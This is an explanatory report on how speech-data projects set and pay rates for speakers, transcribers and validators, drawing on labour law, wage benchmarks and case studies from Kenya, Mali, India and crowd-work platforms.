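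If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a worker there generally can't enforce it against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The EU's Court of Justice can fine the government, but workers don't receive any of that money. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delays with a directive on whistleblowers.

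### A transcription platform, a university and a call-buying app

A company might give transcribers one clip at a time through its software, set the price and block anyone whose accuracy falls below 95 percent. It would be a platform under both instruments, and transcribing is plainly work. In Slovakia, a transcriber could use these facts to invoke the presumption of employment, and if the company failed to rebut it, she would have a right to the minimum wage. Italy has no statutory minimum wage, so a transcriber there would have to rely on a collective agreement. A transcriber in Kenya can't currently use either instrument and would have to rely on Kenyan employment law.

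The second case is a university that builds its own app and pays people to read 300 sentences each. If the app only displays sentences and stores recordings, and staff make all the decisions, it lacks the automated systems that both definitions require. An app that allocates sentences, rejects clips and locks out unreliable speakers comes much closer to meeting them, but the university is still both the organiser and the client. Although neither definition expressly requires the client to be a separate organisation, that is the most natural reading of both, and courts have not yet decided the point.

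A speaker who is paid to read to a specification is probably doing work, unless they are really a research participant. If the university counts as a platform, it must pay what it promised, on time and in full. A speaker who comes for a single session would probably still have no right to a minimum wage. A public university in the EU has another reason to be careful, because people can sometimes enforce a directive directly against a public body when the member state has missed the deadline for putting it into national law.

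Apps such as Neon pay people for recordings of their phone calls. These apps may use automated systems to check calls and calculate payments, but it's doubtful that a user who calls her sister is working. She would have made the call anyway, and the app is paying for permission to use the recording. On that view she is selling a licence, and neither instrument sets a minimum price for it or guarantees payment on time. Her protection comes from contract, consumer and data protection law.

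The answer could change if the app set the topic, required twenty minutes in a particular dialect and withheld payment for calls that didn't meet these requirements, because she would then be producing speech to the app's specifications. Her sister would be in a worse position, since the sister might supply half the conversation without having any agreement with the app.

### Whether pay will rise

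Subasinghe expects the Convention to raise platform workers' pay if governments ratify it and apply it in workers' favour. Clearer information would help workers notice underpayment, and correct classification would entitle many of them to the minimum wage. He also points out that Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia have already extended some pay protections to platform workers who aren't employees. De Stefano calls the duty to consider a wage floor for the self-employed "a clear step forward", but accepts that parts of the Convention are weaker than they should be.

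The existing schemes mainly concern drivers and couriers, so they are an imperfect guide to data work. A meal ordered in New York has to be delivered there, but a platform can send English transcription to a country with no wage floor. Work in a local language is harder to move. If Kenya set a minimum rate for Kikuyu transcription, a platform would struggle to find enough people elsewhere to do it.

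Human Rights Watch reports that employers' delegates pressed for more flexible rules during the negotiations. MacDonald and colleagues, whose law firm represents employers, think the Convention could substantially change the law in many countries but expect little immediate effect in the United States. A fixed budget buys less speech at higher rates. A grant of $15,000 pays for 1,000 validated hours at $15 each, but only about 620 at the $24.17 needed to meet the US federal minimum in the earlier example. That is a good reason to ask for a larger grant or collect fewer hours, but it doesn't justify paying speakers less than a lawful wage.

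Companies could also respond by loosening their control, for example by removing time limits and letting transcribers choose their clips. This would strengthen the case that transcribers are self-employed. They would have more freedom but no wage floor. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is misclassified, so even perfect enforcement would leave most workers' status unchanged.

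Regular transcribers are the most likely to benefit early if they work in EU countries that have implemented the directive, on platforms that tightly control their work. Someone who records for a single afternoon may get a clearer statement of her earnings, but the project will still decide the rate.

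## Setting and paying a speaker's rate

Wage law rarely fixes what a one-off speaker earns, so most projects must set a rate themselves. They can choose a target hourly wage, time the task in a pilot, and convert the wage into a price per clip or validated hour. They then add the speaker's costs and later check what people actually earned. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, recommends much the same order in its *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022). A project that only divides its budget by the hours of speech it wants may never compare its price with a wage.

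### Choosing an hourly wage

The legal minimum wage is the easiest benchmark to look up. Kenya's current order, the *Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026*, took effect on 1 May and raised the city minimum by 12 percent. A general labourer hired by the hour must now get at least Ksh 161.34 in Nairobi and four other cities, and Ksh 90.17 in rural areas, before housing allowance. The minimum is a sensible floor even for speakers who probably aren't employees, but it is a poor target. Paying everyone only their local minimum would give a rural speaker little more than half of what a Nairobi speaker gets for reading the same sentences.

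Some projects use the prevailing local wage instead. *INDICVOICES* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024) describes recording 16,237 people across India in sessions of one to four hours. The researchers counted each session as half a day's work and paid the region's going half-day wage, in an amount the participant agreed to. This rule is easy to explain, and it replaces the pay that a farm labourer probably loses by spending a morning recording. But it also reproduces whatever is wrong with local wages, including lower pay for women. For *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* (2023), researchers in Tanzania based payments on local earnings, so urban participants received $10 and rural ones $5 for the same two interviews.

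A living wage is based on what people need. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (2025) puts it at Ksh 34,604 a month, about $268, in a county where many people speak Kalenjin. This assumes a family of five with 1.74 workers, for whom a basic but decent life costs Ksh 51,646 a month. The *Living Tariff Tool* from WageIndicator, a foundation that publishes wage data, converts monthly wages in Kenya to hourly ones by dividing by 4.333 weeks and then by 45 hours. For Kericho, the result is about Ksh 177 an hour.

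Comparing Ksh 177 an hour with the slightly lower city minimum of Ksh 161 is misleading, because Kenya's hourly minimums are 1.7 to 1.9 times what its monthly minimums work out to per hour. The markup presumably compensates people hired by the hour for having no guarantee of more work. A similar markup for casual work would raise Ksh 177 to a little over Ksh 300. Compared by the month, the rural minimum of Ksh 9,268 is little more than a quarter of the Kericho living wage.

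WageIndicator makes a more careful adjustment, called a Living Tariff. It adds the costs that self-employed people bear themselves, such as social security, equipment and time spent looking for work (*Platform workers and pay*, 2026). WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a small survey of Kenyan data workers, with 57 responses. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women reached the Living Tariff.

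The fourth option is to pay a wage from the buyer's country. The US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour is about Ksh 940 at Ksh 130 to the dollar. The argument for this option is that an hour of Kalenjin speech is worth the same to an American company wherever the speaker lives, so a lower rate lets the company save money because she is poor. The main argument against it is that a fixed grant would buy far fewer hours.

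Researchers seldom adopt this benchmark openly. *Representing 'how you say' with 'what you say'* (2022) comes closest. It compares the earnings of nine British speakers with $15 an hour, a norm among workers on the American crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, rather than with a British wage. The speakers averaged $30.90.

A project can also pay contributors as experts. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that Tattle did this for a safety dataset, paying ₹1,200 an hour, about ten times the usual industry rate in India. An expert rate would suit one of the last fluent speakers of a language better than any labourer's wage. For ordinary reading tasks, the most defensible target is a living wage with an allowance for casual work. A company that can afford its home country's minimum wage has little excuse for paying less than a living wage.

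### Timing the task

A pilot has to time everything the speaker does, including reading instructions, training and listening back to her clips. Partnership on AI advises testing with people like those who will do the main task. University students may read fluently and be used to apps, so timing them would underestimate how long the work takes a sixty-year-old who seldom reads in her own language.

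*STT4SG-350* (2023), which describes a Swiss German collection, explains unusually clearly how its pay was calculated. In the first phase, the researchers asked each participant for half an hour of recordings, counted that as 1.25 hours of work, and paid 70 francs, or 56 francs an hour. In the second phase, they asked for an hour and a half of recordings, counted that as four hours of work, including 15 minutes for set-up, and paid 110 francs, or 27.50 francs an hour. The usual pay for a side job in Switzerland was 25 to 30 francs an hour.

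Other projects can't assume the Swiss ratio applies to them. Javed and colleagues' sessions lasted one to four hours and produced 25 to 35 minutes of audio, so each hour of audio took between 1.7 and 9.6 hours of session time. Besides reading, participants registered, took breaks, answered questions and acted out phone calls.

Set-up time matters most when people record very little. Fifteen minutes of set-up adds ten minutes per recorded hour for someone who records for an hour and a half, but thirty for someone who stops after half an hour. Paying a separate fixed sum for training and registration is simpler.

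The calculation can be simple. For *Towards Speech Dialogue Translation Mediating Speakers of Different Languages* (2023), researchers ran trial tasks with different numbers of utterances, estimated how long each would take, and paid for that time at an hourly wage they had set for each country.

### From an hourly wage to a validated hour

Suppose a project wants speakers to earn a wage *W*, and an hour of submitted audio takes *k* hours to produce. If the project discards a share *r* of the audio, each submitted hour yields only 1 − *r* validated hours. A speaker therefore has to submit 1/(1 − *r*) hours to produce one validated hour, which takes her *k*/(1 − *r*) hours of work. Multiplying by *W* gives the pay for her time, and adding her costs, *c*, gives the rate:

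**P = Wk/(1 − r) + c**

- *P* is the payment per validated hour.
- *W* is the target pay per hour of work, after costs.
- *k* is the number of hours of work per hour of submitted audio.
- *r* is the share of submitted audio, measured by duration, that the project doesn't count.
- *c* is what the speaker spends per validated hour on things like mobile data and travel.

Suppose a reading project in rural Kericho aims to pay the living wage, so *W* is Ksh 177. In its pilot, a speaker takes twenty seconds to choose, read, replay and submit a six-second clip, so *k* is 20/6, or 3.33. The pilot needs 1,000 clips to produce one validated hour. Those clips contain 100 minutes of audio, of which 40 are lost, so *r* is 0.40. Data and travel cost the speaker Ksh 150. The timing and costs are invented, but six-second clips and 1,000 clips per validated hour are realistic for Kenya.

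One validated hour then takes 3.33/0.60, or 5.56 hours of work. At Ksh 177 an hour, that is Ksh 983, and adding Ksh 150 for costs gives a rate of Ksh 1,133 per validated hour. The other benchmarks give very different rates for the same task.

| Benchmark | Target per hour of work | Rate per validated hour |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum, rural Kenya | Ksh 90 | Ksh 651 |
| Legal minimum, Nairobi | Ksh 161 | Ksh 1,046 |
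| Living wage, rural Kericho | Ksh 177 | Ksh 1,133 |
| US federal minimum | Ksh 943 | Ksh 5,386 |

The easiest mistake is to use the validators' rejection rate for *r* when audio is also lost in other ways, such as when software trims silence. In the Kenyan project AfriVoices-KE, the rejection rate was about 5 percent at most, too low to explain why a validated hour of read speech needed 800 to 1,000 sentences. If the Kericho project used 5 percent in the formula, it would offer Ksh 771, and its speakers would earn Ksh 112 an hour after costs instead of Ksh 177.

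### What AfriVoices-KE paid

AfriVoices-KE collected about 3,000 hours in five languages and paid speakers Ksh 2,000, or about $15, per validated hour. Wanzare and colleagues say that all the project's rates were above Kenya's minimum wage. Their pilot figures can be used to check this for speakers.

In the pilot, a raw hour contained about 350 read sentences. If a raw hour takes roughly an hour of work, a speaker completes 35 to 44 percent of a validated hour in that time and earns Ksh 700 to 875, more than four times the current city minimum wage. The margin was probably wider at the time, because much of the recording likely happened under the previous wage order, which set the city rate at Ksh 144.05 according to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage* (2026).

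That assumption is generous, though, because it allows just over ten seconds a sentence, which is enough to read six seconds of text and move on but hardly enough to play the clip back. At twenty seconds a sentence, hourly pay falls to between Ksh 360 and 450. Ignoring her costs, a speaker would have to take 45 to 56 seconds over each sentence before she earned less than the current city minimum. The researchers' statement is therefore well supported for read speech, but Ksh 875 is not a reliable figure for what speakers typically earned.

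More than three-quarters of the collection is spontaneous speech, which had rejection rates of 6 to 17 percent and longer clips, typically 45 to 65 seconds. Suppose a speaker spends a minute choosing a prompt and thinking, talks for 55 seconds, and then listens back. Then *k* is about 3.1, and she earns Ksh 540 to 610 an hour before costs. If these guesses are right, the single rate of Ksh 2,000 paid better for spontaneous speech than for reading, even though rejection was more common. A project that uses both kinds of speech should time them separately.

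Most speakers earned little. The collection's 3,005 hours came from 4,677 speakers, an average of about 39 minutes each, which would have earned the average speaker roughly Ksh 1,285, or $10. More than a quarter of the contributors were unemployed, so the money may have been welcome, but it was too little to live on.

*NaijaS2ST* (2026) describes a Nigerian project that also paid $15, but for a batch of about 250 sentences. That is 6 cents a sentence, more than three times the 1.5 to 1.9 cents paid in Kenya. At twenty seconds a sentence, the Nigerian batch would take 83 minutes and pay $10.80 an hour.

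### Rejected clips, failed uploads, data and travel

The formula makes up for losses on average, but not for each speaker. Someone who loses 17 percent of her recordings earns 12 percent less than someone who loses 6 percent, even if both spend the same time. The losses may not be her fault. In AfriVoices-KE, background noise accounted for 30.5 percent of rejections, and long pauses or slow speech for another 9.4 percent. A speaker can therefore earn less because she lives in a crowded house, has an old phone, or naturally talks slowly or with long pauses.

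Partnership on AI recommends paying for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud. Fairwork, a project that assesses companies' working conditions, says in its principles for AI work that workers should not have to redo work without pay unless the original was demonstrably incomplete or fraudulent. To follow this advice, the Kericho project could pay for every submitted clip, whether or not a validator later accepts it. At 180 clips an hour, an hourly wage of Ksh 177 comes to about Ksh 0.98 a clip, plus costs.

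People may record carelessly if a project pays them even for rejected clips. The project can reduce that risk by checking each person's first twenty clips before they record hundreds more, and by using software to test for noise before they submit. The project should bear most of the cost of rejection because it controls these checks and sets the standard that clips have to meet.

Failed uploads are even harder to blame on the speaker. Wanzare and colleagues report that their app often crashed in the early stages, used a lot of data and ran unreliably on older budget phones, and that poor rural networks delayed uploads. Under a rate per validated hour, a speaker earns nothing for a clip that never reaches the server. Javed and colleagues used Karya's app, which stores recordings offline and uploads them later. Keeping a log on the phone would also let a speaker show what she recorded if the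 files disappear.

Mobile data is an expense for speakers. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at 48 kHz, the standard the Kenyan app checked for, takes up about 346 megabytes an hour, so the 100 minutes in the example would use 576 megabytes. The Kenyan project gave mobilisers and other field staff daily allowances for airtime and internet, but the paper lists no such allowance for speakers. Free Wi-Fi at a recording venue would remove most of this cost, but speakers might have to pay a bus fare to get there.

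A rate per validated hour doesn't cover travel well, because the fare is the same whether someone records for ten minutes or two hours. Refunding fares separately is fairer, and people who turn up and find that the app won't run on their phone should get the refund too. Javed and colleagues' teams sometimes visited participants at home instead, particularly those who were reluctant or unable to travel.

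### Per clip, per session or per day

Payment per clip suits people who record at home in spare moments, because they can stop whenever they like and still be paid for the clips they have finished. But slower speakers earn less per hour, and these may include older people, who may read more slowly or need more help with the app. This conflicts with the effort many projects make to fill quotas for older speakers, who can be hard to recruit, as those over 50 were in Kenya. Fairwork would at least have the project give a realistic time estimate before anyone accepts the task.

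Payment per session gives people a predictable sum. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) reports paying £10 for every 15 minutes of conversation, a sensible unit because neither speaker can speed the other up. The half-day rule in IndicVoices also protects slow speakers. Half a day at Delhi's minimum wage for unskilled work, used here only as an illustration, is about ₹355. Someone who finishes in an hour earns ₹355, while someone who needs four hours still earns the minimum of ₹89 an hour.

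The Indian project also absorbed the cost of ordinary rejections. It required 20 minutes of audio from each participant, so coordinators had them record 25 to 35 in case some clips failed. Staffing added to the cost, because the project hired five to seven coordinators in each district, and one stayed with the participant throughout to check clips on the spot. A small project without such staff may find session pay harder to manage.

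A daily rate makes sense when people travel to a venue and stay there. In Kenya, the statutory daily minimum in the cities is Ksh 868.44, which is less than six hours' pay at the hourly minimum. A payer should therefore decide in advance whether to pay by the day or by the hour, and tell people which.

Any fixed sum needs a rule for people who leave early. The Swiss researchers paid participants in proportion to what they had recorded. *Speech Technologies Datasets for African Under-Served Languages* (Ngue Um, Tyers and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter rule at a recording camp in Cameroon in September 2024. The organisers withheld part of the payment from language teams that had not recorded and validated ten hours by the end of the camp, and released it once they had.

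This kept people contributing, and the teams produced more than 300 validated hours in 30 days. Contributions dropped sharply, and sometimes stopped, once the organisers had paid in full. Ngue Um and colleagues take this as a warning about how long paid participation can last, but it may only show that people did the work they had agreed to do. In either case, withholding money that a speaker has already earned is a poor way to keep her recording. A bonus for finishing would give her a similar incentive, and she would still be paid in full for the work she had done if she stopped early.

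### Checking what people earned

Once recording is under way, a project can replace its estimates with each speaker's actual times, losses and costs. Rearranging the formula then gives the speaker's effective hourly pay as (*P* − *c*)(1 − *r*)/*k*. In *Living Wages and Platform Work* (2026), Daniela Ceccon, WageIndicator's data director, likewise recommends converting the piece rate back to an hourly one and checking whether people can reach a living wage in normal working hours.

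The average time per clip doesn't show whether slower speakers earn the target rate. If half the speakers in the Kericho example took ten seconds a clip and half took thirty, the average would still be twenty, but the slower half would earn Ksh 118 an hour after costs. After ruling out people who simply left the app open, the project should check the earnings of its slowest quarter and top up anyone who falls below the target.

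Raising the rate only for new recruits is less satisfactory. The Swiss project raised its second-phase payment from 110 to 200 francs in the last three weeks to attract people before the deadline, so latecomers got 50 francs an hour for work that had earned others 27.50. Tattle handled spare money better by sharing what remained of its contributor budget among everyone at the end of the project. This added ₹932 to the ₹1,800 paid for each 90-minute workshop, raising the hourly rate from ₹1,200 to about ₹1,820.

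### Getting the money to people

Even when the rate is good, speakers may not trust the payer enough to collect it. In Kenya, many participants were uncomfortable giving the ID and phone numbers needed to pay them. Many also expected cash as soon as they finished recording and were sceptical about the payment schedule. Their suspicion was reasonable, since a stranger was asking for their voice and identity in return for a promise of later payment. Wanzare and colleagues found that it helped to use trusted local mobilisers, set clear expectations at the start and run WhatsApp support groups.

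A project could also pay part of the money on the day, as a fixed sum for attending that doesn't depend on validation, and the rest by a date the speaker knows before she starts. Contributors in Kenya could see on a dashboard how many of their clips validators had accepted, rejected or not yet checked, and they said this motivated them. Such a dashboard could also show the amount owed, which most of them probably wanted to know.

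Mobile money, held in an account linked to a phone number, is the practical choice where few people have bank accounts. Unlike a shopping voucher, it counts as money, and Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template* (2024) asks developers to confirm that workers will get cash. Fees for sending or withdrawing it should be included in *c*, or the project can pay them directly. A minimum withdrawal amount is a bad idea when the average speaker earns $10. The project must also ask whose account it is. If a woman without her own phone gives her husband's number, he receives her pay.

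Payment details should be kept separate from the recordings. *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices* stored phone numbers separately from interview transcripts, and the Kenyan speech project used ID and phone numbers only to process payments.

Some identity checks are hard to avoid. Javed and colleagues found wrong ages and genders on registration forms, some entered deliberately to meet quotas. They also heard more than one voice under the same participant ID, perhaps because a relative had finished the session, and the same voice under several IDs. They then asked each participant for a short video. Only women on the quality team reviewed the videos, and the team deleted them after the check. Women who did not want to appear in a recording could have a live WhatsApp call with a female team member instead. Either check confirms that the voice belongs to the participant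 without requiring her ID number, although a funder or tax authority may still want one.

The pay of coordinators who recruit speakers needs the same care as speakers' pay. AfriVoices-KE paid coordinators for Maasai and Somali Ksh 700 for each recruit who completed a required hour of validated speech, or 35 percent of what the recruit earned for that hour. The 788 Maasai speakers produced only 505 hours between them, so if the published hours are the validated ones, at most 64 percent of the speakers can have reached an hour. If a recruit wanted to stop after 50 minutes, the coordinator stood to lose the whole Ksh 700 and so had a strong reason to press her to continue. A daily wage for coordinators, with perhaps a small fee for each person properly registered, would leave speakers freer to stop.

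## Paying transcribers, validators and other annotators

The rate formula for speakers also works for annotators, but annotators usually spend far longer on each hour of audio. The speaker in the Kericho example worked 5.56 hours to produce a validated hour of read speech, while transcribing an hour of conversation can take 30 hours in a language that people speak every day but rarely write. A price per hour of audio that looks generous can therefore work out to a very low hourly wage.

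### Why an hour of audio can take most of a week

A transcriber plays a few seconds of speech, types what she hears, replays it, corrects the spelling and adds any labels the project requires. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for a 612-hour collection of speech in Bambara, a language spoken mainly in Mali. Transcribers had to write out every stutter, leave grammatical mistakes alone and spell numbers as words. When a speaker said the French *parce que* ("because") with Bambara sounds, they used the dictionary spelling, *paseke*, but they replaced any word pronounced the French way with a code for foreign speech.

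RobotsMali, the laboratory in Bamako that made this collection, also measured how much labour transcription took. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) followed ten transcribers for 25 working days. Software had cut the audio into clips averaging 2.2 seconds and drafted a transcript of each for them to correct. They finished 53.6 hours of audio, and each hour took about 36 hours of labour, assuming that everyone worked eight hours a day. When three of the ten then worked under observation in an office for a day, the average was about 30 hours.

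Both figures are approximate. Logs show that transcribers had the software open for about nine hours a day on average. If they were working all that time, the field figure would be closer to 42 hours, but they may not have been. The office figure is based on three people, whose results ranged from 26 to 36 hours.

The transcribers also differed in speed. According to the logs, the fastest corrected 66 clips an hour and the slowest 21. At a flat price per clip, the fastest would have earned about three times as much per hour as the slowest.

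The work was slow partly because annotators had to fit unfamiliar dialects to a spelling system they rarely used. All nine who answered a survey had degrees and rated their Bambara as good or excellent, but Malian schools teach in French, and six of the nine had studied Bambara for less than three years. Clips longer than 15 seconds, strong accents and background noise also slowed them, and those working at home had to cope with power cuts and poor internet connections.

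### Other languages and better drafts

Professional transcribers typically need three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English, according to industry figures that Diarra and colleagues cite. They attribute most of the difference between English and Bambara to how widely people read and write each language. They therefore estimate that transcription times for languages with a stronger written tradition than Bambara, such as Swahili and Kikuyu, fall between the two, but they did not measure them. For newly documented languages, *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025) cites up to 50 hours per hour of speech.

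The ratio also varies between Bambara projects. An earlier one took about 600 hours to transcribe ten hours of audio, or 60 to one. *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* (Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,260 hours of labour for 39.3 hours of radio broadcasts, or 32 to one. Radio speech is messier than the speech in the cost study, but transcribers could write numbers as numerals and didn't have to follow a single spelling standard. The researchers suspect that these looser rules saved time. A project short of money can try simplifying its instructions before it considers cutting pay.

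Better machine drafts can save much more time. After RobotsMali retrained its software on 98 hours of corrected transcripts, the drafts' word error rate on its own test recordings fell from about 45 to 29 percent. The team then completed 45 hours of audio in about 800 hours, or about 18 hours of work per hour of audio, though practice may account for some of the improvement. In *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025), a linguist working on Yan-nhangu, an Australian language, cut her time from 15 minutes per minute of audio to five, but she tested this on only four minutes of speech.

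The transcribers' corrections improved the Bambara software, so it matters who gains from the time saved. If a project pays by the hour worked, it spends half as much on each hour of audio, and the transcribers may run out of work sooner. If it pays per hour of audio, their hourly pay doubles unless the project lowers the rate. The project should decide who gains before the new drafts arrive.

In *The Full Story*, a reply to critics, the US transcription company Rev credited its technology, including machine drafts, with raising freelancers' hourly earnings by more than 20 percent in three years. But in November 2019 Rev cut its minimum pay from $0.45 to $0.30 per audio minute with two days' notice, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2019). Someone working only at the minimum would have had to become 50 percent faster to earn as much per hour as before.

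### Which hour did AfriVoices-KE pay for?

Wanzare and colleagues report that AfriVoices-KE paid its transcribers Ksh 5,000 (about $38) "per hour", but do not make clear whether this means an hour of work or an hour of audio. Transcribers earned Ksh 5,000 per hour of work if it means the former, but only about Ksh 167 if it means the latter and they worked at the pace of the Bambara office trial.

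The paper doesn't report how long transcription took, so the Ksh 167 is an illustration rather than a record of what anyone in Kenya earned. The table shows how the figure changes with the pace of transcription.

| Hours of work per hour of audio | Where the pace comes from | Pay per hour of work at Ksh 5,000 per audio hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Slower end of the usual range for English | Ksh 833 |
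| 18 | Bambara with better drafts | Ksh 278 |
| 30 | Bambara, office trial | Ksh 167 |
| 36 | Bambara, at home | Ksh 139 |
| 60 | Earlier Bambara project | Ksh 83 |

The rate of Ksh 5,000 per hour is probably for an hour of audio, not an hour of work. If it were for an hour of work, a transcriber would earn Ksh 40,000 in an eight-hour day, more than the monthly living wage in rural Kericho. The project transcribed about 1,155 hours of spontaneous speech in Dholuo, Somali and Maasai alone. If each hour of audio took thirty hours to transcribe, paying Ksh 5,000 per hour of work would have cost about $1.3 million, compared with $44,000 at the same rate per hour of audio.

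The researchers' statement that every role earned more than the minimum wage therefore depends on how fast transcribers worked. Under the previous city minimum of Ksh 144.05 an hour, it is true if they took less than about 35 hours to transcribe an hour of audio. Some conditions in Kenya, such as Kikuyu's longer written tradition, probably made the work faster than in Mali, but others probably made it slower. The spontaneous clips were far longer than the 15 seconds at which Bambara transcribers began to struggle, and the paper mentions no machine drafts. Transcribers also had to listen for noisy or off-topic clips and reject them before transcribing, and a rate per transcribed hour may not cover that time.

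Validators of spontaneous speech were paid Ksh 3 for each prompt-and-recording pair. To earn the current city minimum of Ksh 161.34 an hour, a validator would have to check 54 clips an hour, or one every 67 seconds. If she listens to a 55-second clip in full, she has 12 seconds left to judge it and open the next one. She could earn more by skipping the end. The paper calls these "validated" pairs, and if that means only accepted ones, she would also earn nothing for rejecting a bad recording.

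The $10 to $50 "per hour" that Ashungafac and colleagues report for transcribers in AfriSwitch is ambiguous in the same way. If it means per hour of audio, and each hour of audio took six hours to transcribe, transcribers earned between $1.67 and $8.33 per hour of work. A contract can avoid this problem by stating whether "hour" means audio or work and, if it means audio, how long the work should take.

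### Paying by the piece, by the hour or by the workshop

The usual argument for piece rates is that they reward skill and let people work at their own pace. Rev makes this argument, saying that many skilled transcriptionists earn $15 an hour or more while slower ones earn less. Rev says it currently pays transcriptionists $0.40 to $1.10 per audio minute, which comes to between $4 and $22 per hour of work at the usual pace for transcribing English. The range is wide even though English is easy to transcribe compared with other languages in this section.

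Transcription speed depends on the recording as well as the worker. A crowded discussion can take several times as long to transcribe as a clear monologue, so under a flat piece rate the transcriber earns less per hour for it. A project can pay more for difficult audio, but it has to judge difficulty correctly. Rev set prices with an algorithm, and one of its transcribers complained in 2019 that some of the lowest-priced files had terrible sound. Transcribers would lose less on misjudged files if they could return a file after listening to a minute of it and be paid for that minute.

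*AI Capitalism's Hidden Labor*, an account by a transcriber in Canada who corrected Spanish transcripts for Google through a staffing agency, describes a move from hourly pay to piece rates. The agency first paid $12 an hour and set targets for how much audio to process. It then laid the transcriber off and offered the same work freelance at $4 per approved audio minute. A three-minute clip took 30 to 40 minutes, so the new rate came to $18 to $24 an hour in theory, but the transcriber never made more than $90 in a week.

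That sum represents only four or five hours of approved work. By then, about a hundred people were competing for clips, and the audio had changed from phone calls with one or two speakers to YouTube videos with as many as a dozen. Nobody paid for training, waiting for a reviewer or fixing transcripts that failed review. An intermediary also took a cut. This is one person's experience, up to June 2020, but it shows why transcribers can earn little even when the piece rate looks respectable.

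Such a system makes disputes over rejected work hard to avoid, because the worker loses money whenever a reviewer disagrees with her. Sometimes the worker and the reviewer are both right. In the Yan-nhangu test, for example, the linguist found passages where both the software's version and the existing transcript sounded acceptable to her. A fair rule would be to pay for the first submission and a normal round of corrections, and to send repeated disagreements to a second reviewer.

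Hourly pay shifts the risk of difficult audio from annotators to the project, which chose the recordings and can better bear it. It also removes the reward for rushing. But annotators may work slowly, and the project may respond with quotas that pressure them to rush again. Hourly rates are easier to set for short checking tasks. *WorldSpeech* (2026) paid $15.50 an hour to people who compared clips of 5 to 15 seconds with their transcripts. It recruited them on Prolific, a site for finding research participants, but could not find raters there for the languages with the least data.

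Workers paid by the hour may also go unpaid while they wait for tasks. In a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, the median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent of respondents were paid when no tasks were available. For someone with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week would reduce effective pay from $15 to about $13.60 an hour.

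A fixed fee can work if the project checks it against how long the work actually takes. *AudioCALM* (2026) paid listeners a fixed fee to rate computer-generated audio, aiming for $15 an hour. The median listener took 22 minutes and earned about $16.40 an hour, including bonuses, but a listener who took 33 minutes for the same payment would have earned about $11 an hour. Anyone who stopped early kept the money for completed clips.

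Workshop pay suits tasks that require discussion, such as agreeing on how to spell a dialect word. Everyone receives the same amount for attending, so nobody loses money by raising a difficulty or helping someone else. Some sessions will produce very little, but the project still pays for them.

### Tattle and the price of expertise

Tattle, an Indian civic-technology group, paid annotators for workshops when it treated them as experts. Its work was on text about online abuse, not speech. In the project that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied most closely, 23 people wrote Hindi prompts in six online workshops to test whether AI models respond safely on hate and sex-related crimes. They included journalists, social workers and psychologists who had experienced such harms or worked with victims.

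Every contributor received ₹1,200 (about $13.50) an hour, whether they mainly discussed cases or wrote prompts. For an earlier dataset of about 8,000 tweets, Tattle had paid per task so that people could take as long as they liked. Contributors told the researchers they had no strong preference between the two methods.

Contributors' views of the equal rate varied with their financial circumstances. One contributor, an assistant professor, saw the money as something like a gift or a prize, while others were freelancers or on short contracts. Most were satisfied, but a former contributor, an author and technology policy consultant, declined to join because they expected higher pay. Paying according to need would have meant asking people about their finances and paying them differently for the same work. An equal rate is easier to defend if it is high enough for a freelancer to give up other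 work. Tattle also divided the leftover budget equally.

Such recognition is unusual. Joan Kinyua, a data workers' advocate quoted by GIJN, an investigative journalism network, said that annotators with a PhD "get paid like everybody else". Tattle's rate was so far above the industry's that its bids could look expensive to funders. It won this contract only as a pilot and doubted that anyone would fund the approach on a larger scale. An experienced data worker who had founded her own firm told the researchers that new companies quote very low prices to win contracts, which puts fairer employers at a disadvantage.

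The pilot did not cost much. Even if all 23 people had attended every workshop, their pay, including the leftover funds, would have come to about $4,200, or roughly $2 for each of the 2,000 planned prompts. Transcription would cost much more. At ₹1,200 an hour and the Bambara pace of thirty hours of work per hour of audio, transcribing one hour would cost about $400, and a thousand hours about $400,000.

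Few language projects have that much money, but they don't have to transcribe everything. RobotsMali could afford to correct only about 40 of the 161 hours in its radio collection. Training a model on 33 of those hours still cut its error rate on similar broadcasts from 44 to 37 percent.

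## Recruiting through crowd-work platforms

A project that needs twenty people to listen to clips for fifteen minutes each can post the job on a crowd-work site and has little reason to hire annotators or run workshops. The client doesn't interview workers and may never learn their names. These sites suit short checking and listening tasks best, though clients also use them for transcription and recording. Workers' earnings depend on the advertised price and the platform's rules about who gets paid, and those rules can reduce their effective hourly pay well below the advertised rate.

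### From posted price to payment

Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the best-known microtask site for two decades, until Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026. It once connected more than 500,000 workers with paid tasks, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Its rules still matter because other sites use similar ones and because the best studies of earnings examined its workers.

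The client, called a requester, split a job into small tasks and set a price for each. Workers chose tasks from a list, but the client could limit a task to workers with an approval rate above, for example, 95 percent. A worker who accepted a task could submit it or give it up, which Amazon called returning it. Workers earned nothing for returned tasks. The client then approved or rejected submitted work, depending on whether they found it satisfactory, according to Pew Research Center. If the client did nothing for 30 days, Amazon approved the work automatically.

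According to Amazon's *Pricing*, the platform charged the client a fee of 20 percent on top of the worker's pay, plus another 20 percent if the client wanted ten or more people to do the same task. Paying ten people $1 each to rate a clip cost $14. The minimum fee was one cent, so Amazon earned as much as the worker on a one-cent task.

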